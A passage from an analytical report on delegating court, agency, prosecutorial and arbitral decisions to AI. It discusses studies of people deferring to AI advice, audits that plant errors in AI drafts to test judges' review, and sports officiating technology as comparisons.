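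People did much worse in the experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The 1,372 participants solved short puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the AI followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". In another experiment, half of the 450 participants received a small bonus and were told at once whether each answer was right. This raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Judges have more training than these participants and usually have to give reasons, so the percentages may not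 apply to courts.

Teachers who review marks are a closer comparison. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, the 1,339 teachers corrected overly harsh scores less often when they had the AI label, but the label made no measurable difference for overly generous ones. If judges behave the same way, they would be less likely to correct an excessive sentence in an AI's draft than in a clerk's.

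The largest experiment with real judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, who decided an average of 115 cases a month, to one of three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third only the general course. In a district with the median share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3 per cent more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. But in about a fifth of their logged prompts, judges asked for something close to the decision itself, such as which outcome was right, or for reasoning or an order with little input of their own.

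A steady appeal rate is some evidence that the judges did not become careless. Discretion flattening would not show up in the appeal rate, because a party who loses because of a lawful choice usually has no ground for appeal. The researchers did not plant mistakes in JudgeGPT's answers to see whether the judges would notice.

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a different risk in Shenzhen, where judges first decide the outcome, then have the model write reasons for it, which they revise. Because the model's reasons support whatever outcome the judge has already chosen, they may strengthen a mistaken first impression. Liu and Li tested this on judges and found mixed evidence.

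No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges AI drafts with known errors and counted how many the judges caught. None appears to have varied the outcome that a draft recommends and measured how much the judges' orders changed. Claims that judges do or don't sign whatever AI writes mostly extrapolate from studies of students, teachers and people solving puzzles.

### Dividing the work or sharing it

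Some legal scholars conclude that judges should not supervise a machine doing the judge's own task. They would divide a case into narrow tasks and give each one entirely to either a person or a machine. A machine could transcribe the hearing, sort the documents and remove names from the published judgment. The judge would find the facts and write the ruling without an AI draft to correct.

Research on people who monitor automated systems finds that their attention fades when a system is nearly always right. People are also bad at noticing errors in tasks they do poorly themselves, which are the tasks they most want help with. Skills decline as well. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) cite a study of auditors in which those who had mainly used support software were less able to do audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. They add that AI gives few signs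 that it is failing, whereas a radiologist can see that a patient has moved during a scan.

The argument is strongest on how courts choose their tools. A court may buy a system that it would never trust to work alone, because it expects the judge to catch the mistakes. If the judge doesn't, the court has delegated the task to a system that nobody tested working alone. So it could be safer to delegate the count of late nights openly, to a system with a known error rate, than to have a busy judge nominally oversee a worse one. The scholars who favour dividing the work would not go that far, because they doubt that AI understands language well enough to find facts. That doubt looks weaker now that models beat lawyers at recovering missing contract terms.

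Some tasks don't separate cleanly. When the neighbour mentioned sleeping in a car park, she was answering a question about dates. For such tasks, these scholars look to a proposal by Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms. Green's proposal would require an institution to publish a written justification for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. Without that evidence, the court would have to choose between the human and the machine, and might have to ban the AI from the task.

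In the "simulated judgments" model, the AI helps write the opinion and the judge keeps control of it. Akdemir and colleagues sort the objections into technical, epistemic, procedural and legitimacy concerns, and ask which are real limits and which a court could address through better oversight, design or governance. In *The agentic referee* (2026), Schwartz makes a related proposal to let courts explore AI adjudication openly while judges remain responsible for every decision.

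A full draft can help with mixed questions where a strict division of tasks cannot. It shows how a finding about noise levels leads to a conclusion about what is unreasonable, and then to a specific hour, so the judge can test each step. But the approach depends on her doing so. A strict division is also easier to enforce, because a court can record who performed each task, while "control" over a draft can mean anything from rewriting it to having the power to reject it. Some judges would refuse to work from such a draft anyway. One British judge quoted in Village Magazine said that nobody else would write anything in a judgment he or she handed down.

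On the present evidence, a strict division suits tasks whose results a court can test, such as transcription or matching recordings to dates. Simulated judgments could suit mixed questions in courts that can show their judges change the drafts.

### A procedure for the workshop case

The American judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell describes her own practice in Law360's *Judges On AI*. She studies the issues and forms a preliminary view before she reads a clerk's memo, then verifies what she needs to before deciding. AI is often in the same place, in the middle of the process and not at either end. The workshop judge could turn that habit into six steps:

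1. She reads the diary, the invoices and both sides' statements, and lists every question she has to answer. Only then does she ask the AI system whether she has missed any.
2. She sorts them into questions of information and questions of authority, and splits the mixed ones, such as whether the noise was unreasonable.
3. She records a provisional view before she sees any AI answer or draft: about 35 late nights, unreasonable, stop at ten, £2,000.
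4. She asks for several drafts, each with the best available reasons. One stops the machines at nine, one at ten, and one at eleven with a lined wall. Another refuses an injunction and awards more money, and the last dismisses the claim.
5. She logs every change from her provisional view, with the reason for it.
6. Someone else in the court audits a sample of cases, including some of hers.

The list matters because, as Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* says, "judgment is not one decision". A judge who thinks only about who should win may not notice that a draft also settles a dozen smaller questions.

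Suppose the AI system finds five late nights in the recordings that the judge had overlooked. She listens to them and changes her count from 35 to 40, which is what the assistance is for. She also raises the damages from £2,000 to £3,000. If she did so because the drafts cited higher awards in similar cases, she can check those cases and give that reason in her judgment. If she did so only because £3,000 appeared in three of the drafts, the figure has probably anchored her, and she may notice this when she reads the log. She also reads the best argument for eleven o'clock and decides to keep ten.

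The third step would do little good without the fourth. The judges in Liu and Li's study also decided first, but the model then wrote only in support of their decision, whereas here most of the drafts argue against the judge's provisional view. Nielsen and colleagues likewise recommend showing several AI outputs side by side and keeping a record of the queries. Even five drafts can leave out a sixth option, such as allowing the joiner three late evenings a year, so the judge should write down the orders she is considering before she asks for any drafts.

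The procedure would add perhaps an hour or two to the noise case. A court that spends four minutes on a file could not follow it and would have to rely mainly on the audit.

### What a 98 per cent acceptance rate hides

A court might report that its judges accept 98 per cent of AI drafts unchanged. That could mean the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them. For example, two hypothetical courts, Northgate and Southgate, might each receive 1,000 drafts and send back 20. Northgate's judges read carefully and send back only drafts with a serious error, while Southgate's judges sign nearly everything and send drafts back for poor formatting.

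| | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted | 980 | 980 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 25 | 100 |
| Faulty drafts sent back | 20 | 2 |
| Faulty drafts signed | 5 | 98 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Let *q* be the share of drafts with a serious error, *d* the share of those that judges send back, and *f* the share of sound drafts that they send back. The acceptance rate is then

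*q* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*)

For Northgate, *q* is 0.025, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0. For Southgate, *q* is 0.1 and both *d* and *f* are 0.02. Both courts have an acceptance rate of 0.98. A court that knows only its acceptance rate has one equation with three unknowns, so it can't work out *d*, the number that shows whether its judges are reviewing the drafts.

An auditor can measure *d* directly by planting one serious error in each of 50 sound drafts and counting how many the judges catch. The auditor might change forty late nights to forty-six, or reverse what a precedent decided. A test of 50 drafts gives only a rough estimate. Northgate's judges caught 40 errors, which is compatible with a true rate from about two-thirds to nine-tenths, but this is enough to show that Northgate reviews its drafts better than Southgate does.

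The auditor should plant errors only in closed cases, mixed in with live ones, so that none can reach a real party. The errors should resemble the ones the system actually makes, since a judge who spots a misspelt month may still miss a reversed precedent. The auditor must also count the sound drafts that judges send back, because a judge who rejected everything would catch every error. Telling judges their results may make them more alert, as feedback and a bonus did for Shaw and Nave's participants.

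This test doesn't work for the stopping hour, because no lawful hour is an error. The auditor can instead randomly split judges into two groups and give everyone the same closed file, with a draft recommending nine o'clock for the first group and one recommending eleven for the second. Suppose the first group orders the joiner to stop at half past nine on average, and the second at half past ten. The drafts were two hours apart and the average orders are one hour apart, so the judges gave the draft a weight *w* of one half, in the same sense as for the predicted damages award. If *w* were close to 1, the drafts would be determining the hour. That could happen even at Northgate, where judges are good at finding mistakes, because a draft that recommends a lawful hour contains no mistake for them to find.

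## Umpires, agencies, prosecutors and arbitrators

In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its human line judges with cameras and a computer that call balls in or out. Sport is a useful test of the thesis about delegation because it has handed more rulings to machines than courts have, and its leagues publish the results.

American judges compare themselves to umpires. John Roberts, now Chief Justice, told the Senate in 2005 that a judge's job is to "call balls and strikes". His critics usually reply that baseball has clear-cut answers and law does not. Tallarita (2026) argues in *Calling Balls and Strikes* that both sides are wrong about baseball, because even calling balls and strikes takes interpretation.

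### The umpire's view and the umpire's word

The sociologist Harry Collins uses two terms to describe an umpire's position. "Epistemological privilege" means having a better view than other people. Stauff (2023), in *Transparency and Controversy in Sports*, explains that referees stand close to the action and have trained to classify what they see. "Ontological authority" means that something is so because the umpire calls it so. In *This is not a penalty!* (Collins, 2020), referees use this authority to turn a continuous stream of events into a few categories, such as goal or no goal.

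These terms describe the official, while "epistemic" and "constitutive" describe the questions the official has to answer. A tennis umpire has ontological authority even over where a ball landed, which is a question of information. Her ruling, like that of Hart's scorer, can therefore be final and still mistaken.

When umpires had the best view, spectators could presume that their calls were fair. Slow-motion replays gave television viewers a better view than the umpire's. According to the abstracts on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page, viewers could then question calls on good grounds, but the umpire still had the authority to make them.

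The philosopher Alva Noë described rival theories of umpiring in a 2011 essay carried by New Hampshire Public Radio. According to "External Realism", a runner is safe or out whatever the umpire says, and the umpire is a measuring instrument that a better one could replace. According to "Internal Anti-Realism", the call makes the runner safe or out, so replacing the umpire would be as odd as replacing a player. The first theory explains how there can be bad calls, while the second accounts for the fact that "strike" is not a term in physics. Noë thinks that calling a strike means judging that the batter ought to have hit the pitch.

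Noë prefers "Internal Realism", the view that there are facts about strikes and runners, but only within the game. If so, a league that changes how it measures strikes may also change what a strike is. Law has such facts too. The planer would have made the same noise in a country without courts, but it could not have been a legal nuisance there.

In 2010 the umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe, which deprived the pitcher Armando Galarraga of a perfect game (one in which no opponent reaches base). Joyce apologised after seeing the replay, but the league let the call stand. In *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, Griffioen defends a limited version of the view that the call makes the runner safe. The apology is hard to explain on that view, since Joyce seems to have apologised for getting something wrong.

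### Line calls in tennis and cricket

A ball that touches the line is in, and human officials often can't see whether it did. *Scientific approaches to technological officiating aids in game sports*, a review by Kolbinger and Lames (2017), cites an estimate that officials got 8.2 per cent of calls wrong when the ball landed within ten centimetres of the line. In the years when players could ask for an electronic check, about a quarter to two-fifths of their challenges succeeded.

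The tracking system also makes errors, because it reconstructs the bounce from a limited number of camera images. One laboratory comparison in the review found that the system's virtual footprint for fast, flat shots was 7.1 per cent too wide. The edge of a real footprint is also blurred, since single fibres of a ball's felt can extend it by up to ten millimetres. Tennis nevertheless treats the computer's answer as exact. Collins calls this "false transparency", because viewers think they are watching what happened rather than an estimate of it.

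Cycling handles the same difficulty by defining the finish line. At the end of the 2021 Amstel Gold Race, television pictures seemed to show Tom Pidcock ahead, but the official photo finish gave the race to Wout van Aert. Stauff explains that under the rules the photo-finish camera establishes where the line is, and the paint on the road only approximates it, so the camera could not be wrong about the line's position. The sport's governing body chose this definition, and a better camera could not have replaced that choice.

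Cricket uses ball-tracking differently. When a ball hits a batter's leg, the umpire may have to decide whether it would otherwise have hit the stumps. If a player asks for a review and the predicted path is too close to call, the umpire's decision stands. The rule works like a standard of proof, since the system must show that the umpire was wrong. Two identical paths can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on the umpire's original decision, which annoys some commentators. Cardiff University's *Bad call* (2016) praises cricket for using technology to support umpires rather than overrule them.

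In July 2025, an operator at Wimbledon switched off part of the electronic line-calling system by mistake, and it made no call when a shot by Sonay Kartal landed long. Wimbledon still had a chair umpire, who ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal's opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, said he told her afterwards that he had also seen the ball land out. He could have called it himself, but he no longer made such calls as part of his normal work. Courts that keep a human judge as a safeguard against a failing system could have the same problem.

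### Offside by two centimetres

Football's offside rule stops attackers from waiting near the opponents' goal for a pass. Roughly, a player is offside if he is closer to the goal than all but one defender when a teammate passes the ball. England's Premier League introduced video assistant referees (VAR) in 2019, and officials at a remote site began drawing lines on television frames to check for offside.

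VAR's offside lines looked exact, but they depended on which frame someone chose as the start of the pass. At 50 frames a second, a player sprinting at ten metres a second moves 20 centimetres between frames. Collins cites a newspaper calculation that the error could have been 13 centimetres in a match where VAR had ruled a player offside by 2.4 centimetres. Newer equipment has reduced this problem. At the 2022 World Cup, a sensor inside the ball recorded its movement 500 times a second, and a player sprinting at the same speed moves only two centimetres between readings.

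Collins has another objection, which better equipment wouldn't resolve. People accept that a golf ball that topples in at the edge of the hole counts as much as one that drops into the middle. But the offside rule exists to prevent an unfair advantage, and advantage comes in degrees. A player who is a finger's width ahead gains nothing from it. Collins would leave such cases to the referee's judgment and give attackers the benefit of the doubt.

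A statistician told him that allowing attackers an extra foot would change nothing, because any rule with two outcomes needs a cut-off and people would argue about the last millimetre of that foot. The statistician is right that the arguments would continue, but the league still has to choose where to put the cut-off, or whether to use a vaguer test, and it can't make that choice by measuring. Exact measurement also made the old cut-off harder to defend, because officials using it enforced the rule in cases where the rule had no purpose. A court that measured noise to the decibel might also find that nobody had thought carefully about the limit.

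Referees formally kept the final decision and could look at a screen beside the pitch before accepting the remote officials' view. According to Collins, referees in England had used the screen once by early January 2020, about halfway through the first season. The league then advised them to use it more.

### Baseball's first season of challenges

In baseball, the umpire behind the batter classifies each pitch that the batter lets pass as a strike or a ball. It is a strike if it crosses the strike zone, an invisible box over home plate. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send him to first base. The rulebook places the top of the zone midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the kneecap.

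Umpires never applied this definition strictly. In *What Do Umpires Do Exactly?*, Piacente (2017) counts twelve redefinitions of the strike zone since 1876 and notes that batting averages hardly moved, as if umpires were following some other rule. Tallarita thinks the gap between the text and practice reflects a shared understanding of how people ought to play the game. On that view, a machine that enforced the text would impose a rule the sport never really had.

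Major League Baseball therefore had to define a strike before a machine could call one. For the challenge system introduced in 2026, it defined the zone as a flat rectangle as wide as the plate, running from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. For a six-foot batter, that is about 49 to 98 centimetres above the ground. No camera could have shown that the upper limit should be 53.5 per cent rather than 55. *Why You Don't Have to Choose between Accuracy and Human Officiating*, a 2019 article, argues more generally that an official can be accurate only by some criterion, and that people choose the criterion according to what they value. If they valued human umpires enough, they could choose criteria that humans find easy to apply.

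Umpires still call every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may immediately appeal a call to the tracking system. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that 5,686 of the 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season succeeded. Catchers, who see the pitch best, won 59 per cent of their challenges, and batters won 49 per cent.

That doesn't mean umpires were wrong more than half the time, because players challenge only the calls they doubt. Each team loses the right to challenge after two failures, so players also save challenges for important moments. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that players had challenged 2.6 per cent of ball and strike calls. Since 54 per cent of challenges succeeded, about 1.4 per cent of those calls were overturned. Many mistakes must also have gone unchallenged.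 The 2019 article cites more than 34,000 wrong calls in the 2018 season. If umpires still made that many, the challenges corrected about one in six.

Baseball treats other calls more cautiously. When a team asks for a video review of whether a runner was safe, officials overturn the call only if the evidence is clear and convincing. In 2026 they reviewed 1,294 such challenges and let 367 calls stand because the video was inconclusive. The tracking system for pitches has no category for inconclusive calls. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto says umpires dislike having a call overturned by less than a tenth of an inch. If the system's own error is larger than that, baseball is overturning the umpire's uncertain call in favor of another uncertain one.

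| Call | Who calls first | What happens in a very close case |
|---|---|---|
| In or out at Wimbledon | The tracking system | Its answer is final |
| Whether the ball would have hit the stumps | The umpire | The umpire's call stands |
| Offside in the Premier League | The match officials | Video officials rely on their measurement |
| Ball or strike in Major League Baseball | The umpire | The tracking system prevails if a player challenges |
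| Safe or out in Major League Baseball | The umpire | The umpire's call stands |

The sports in the table use similar cameras but allocate authority differently. Better information therefore doesn't determine who has authority, which supports treating the two as separate questions. At Wimbledon, the computer's call is binding without a human ruling, as are Estonia's automatic payment orders.

None of these machines chooses among several permitted rulings, so human officials still do that. In 1983 George Brett hit a home run with a bat that had pine tar too far up the handle. The umpires measured the tar and called him out, as the rules seemed to require. The league's president restored the home run because he held that teams should not win or lose on technicalities. A machine could have measured the tar more precisely, but that would not have settled the dispute, which was about whether the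 extra tar should matter.

### Benefits offices and job centres

Public agencies decide far more cases than courts do, and most are routine. A benefits office may need only an applicant's age, income and address to decide a claim. German law draws almost the same line as the thesis. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has let a machine issue a complete administrative decision if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A computer may therefore calculate a fee from a table, but a human must decide whether to waive it out of compassion.

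Agencies can still get the information part badly wrong. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It often took someone's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she was on benefits from January. The system would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the agency would demand that she repay money she had been entitled to. She would then have to find old payslips to prove that she didn't owe the debt.

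Her income in each fortnight was a question of information, so by the thesis the agency could delegate it. But the system calculated her average income instead, and the agency treated the result as proof. The agency also made her disprove the debt, which shifted the burden of proof without authority from the legislature. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was not lawful. An agency can therefore delegate a question of information only if the system answers that question and meets the standard of proof set by law.

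Other agency decisions involve policy trade-offs. An environmental regulator can estimate how many illnesses a stricter limit on soot would prevent and how many jobs it would eliminate, but it still has to decide how many job losses to accept to prevent those illnesses. Critics of AI in government say that a model's output can look neutral even when it depends on such a choice.

In 2018 Austria's employment service presented a model that sorted unemployed people by their chances of finding work. Those in the middle group would get the most expensive help, such as training courses, while people with poor chances would mostly get cheaper support. The model lowered a person's score for being a woman and lowered it further if she had caring duties, but it did not lower men's scores for caring duties.

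Those deductions may have been accurate as forecasts, because employers do treat mothers worse. The agency could also say that the lower score moved some women from the top group into the middle one, where they would get more help. But no forecast could show that the middle group should come first. An agency that wanted to help the people in most need would have used the same scores to spend the money on the bottom group. The thesis works well as a diagnosis here because it separates a forecast that statisticians can test from a spending rule that ministers should have to defend.

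### Whether to bring a case at all

A judge has to decide the case that the parties bring, but a prosecutor can decide not to bring one. Suppose the council formally orders the joiner to obey the planning condition, so that ignoring the order is a criminal offence. He ignores it for a month, then lines his wall, and the neighbour now sleeps well. The council could still prove the offence, but whether to prosecute him is a constitutive question, and if the council decides not to, no court considers the matter.

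The Code for Crown Prosecutors, which governs public prosecutors in England and Wales, separates the question of information from the question of authority. The prosecutor first asks whether the evidence makes a conviction more likely than not. If it does, the prosecutor asks whether the public interest requires a prosecution, considering factors such as the harm done and the suspect's age. The first stage looks like a forecast that a machine could learn to make from a court's past verdicts.

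Under the Code for Crown Prosecutors, prosecutors must consider what an impartial jury would do if it followed the law. In 2009 the High Court ruled against prosecutors who had dropped a case in which a man said that an attacker had bitten off part of his ear. They had dropped it because the man had a history of mental illness and they thought a jury would not believe him. The court warned against a "bookmaker's approach" that predicts verdicts from experience of similar cases. A model trained on verdicts takes the same approach. If juries have often disbelieved mentally ill witnesses, the model will predict acquittals in cases that depend on such witnesses. If prosecutors then drop those cases, juries will have no chance to judge the witnesses more fairly.

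So even the first stage involves choosing whose verdict to predict, but the law has already made that choice. A machine could help test the evidence, for instance by checking a witness's account against phone records. It could also remove information. California now requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a file that conceals the suspect's race, then review the full file and record any change. Software can redact the file, while a human makes both decisions.

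The public-interest stage provides some of the best support for the second half of the thesis, because of a problem that rarely arises in court. Prosecutors show mercy mostly by taking no action, and they seldom explain why in public. If a machine declined to charge a thousand people, few of them would complain, and outsiders would struggle to see what policy it was following. A legislature could still give a machine this power, but the public would have unusually little information for deciding whether to take it back.

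### An arbitrator that writes the first draft

Arbitration is a private form of judging. Two companies agree, usually in their contract, that an arbitrator will settle their disputes, and courts then enforce the arbitrator's award. The arbitrator's authority comes from the companies' consent, backed by law. An architect can be an arbitrator without having been a judge. If the parties may choose an architect, a functionalist will ask why they may not choose an AI system.

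France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only human beings ("natural persons") to arbitrate domestic cases. Where the law has no such rule, the parties' agreement might be enough to authorize an AI arbitrator, and the "choice of model" clause that Arbel and Hoffman suggest would come close to such an agreement.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and want a decision based on documents, without a hearing. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with advice from experienced arbitrators.

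A subcontractor might claim $60,000 for extra wiring that the main contractor says it never ordered. Both companies submit their documents. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties say whether the summaries are accurate. It then assesses the evidence and arguments and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

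The step in which parties correct the summary would have let the joiner point out that he never made the admission in the workshop summary. Courts could copy this step whatever they think about AI judges.

In this report's terms, the AAA's system assists and the human decides, but the system drafts an answer to every question in the dispute. Whether anyone ordered the wiring is a question of information. If the contract set no price for it, the arbitrator may have to choose a reasonable one, and several sums could be reasonable. The arbitrator may simply accept the draft's figure, as a judge might accept the stopping hour in a draft order. That figure may also reflect what arbitrators awarded in past cases, which these two companies never agreed to follow.

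When the AAA introduced the system, it had only predictions of the time and money the system would save. Even large savings would not show whether the arbitrator or the system was deciding cases. To find out, the association would need to run the same audits as a court, using planted errors and drafts that recommend different sums. Accuracy matters more in arbitration than in court, because American judges can overturn an award if there was fraud or bias or the arbitrator exceeded their powers, but ordinarily not because the arbitrator misread the evidence or the law.

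Arbitration is the clearest challenge to the claim that authority must belong to a human, because the parties can agree to be bound by a machine's decision. A building contractor and its subcontractor, both with lawyers, can weigh the risks of doing so. Consent is weaker when a bank puts an arbitration clause on page 30 of a customer's account terms. An arbitration agreement also binds only the people who made it. If the subcontractor's wiring starts a fire next door, the neighbor can sue both companies, whatever an arbitrator has decided between them. Courts exist partly for people like her, who never agreed to arbitration, and a machine that ruled on her case would have to get its authority from the law.
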